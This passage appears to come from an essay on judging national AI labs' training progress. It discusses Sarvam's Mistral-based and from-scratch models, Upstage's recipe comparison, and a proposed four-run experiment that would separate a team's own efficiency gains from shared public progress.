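India's two best-known national models are even harder to compare. Sarvam AI built Sarvam-M on a model from the French company Mistral, but trained Sarvam 105B from scratch. Leaving out Mistral's compute would make Sarvam-M look far too efficient, and even with that compute included, its score would mostly measure Mistral's skill. Comparing the two models can't show whether Sarvam got better at pretraining, because Sarvam pretrained only one of them. Sarvam could test for progress in post-training by applying its old and new methods to the same base model.

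Upstage's comparison of its old and new data recipes is the closest to a clean test of tacit know-how, because equal compute and model size rule out most other explanations. But a team that had only copied six months of published improvements would get the same result.

A team could separate its own gains from shared progress with two more small runs. Besides training with its own old and new recipes, it would train with the best public recipe available at each date. If its own recipe became three times as efficient while the public one became twice as efficient, the team's own gain would be 1.5-fold. The two public runs measure shared progress directly, so the estimate needs no outside figure for it. Both recipes would need access to the same teacher models at each date, because otherwise the team's apparent gain could come from using a better teacher. Four runs of a 7-billion-parameter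 model on 138 billion tokens each would take about 15,000 H100-hours in total. A Korean finalist with 1,000 B200s could finish them in less than a day.
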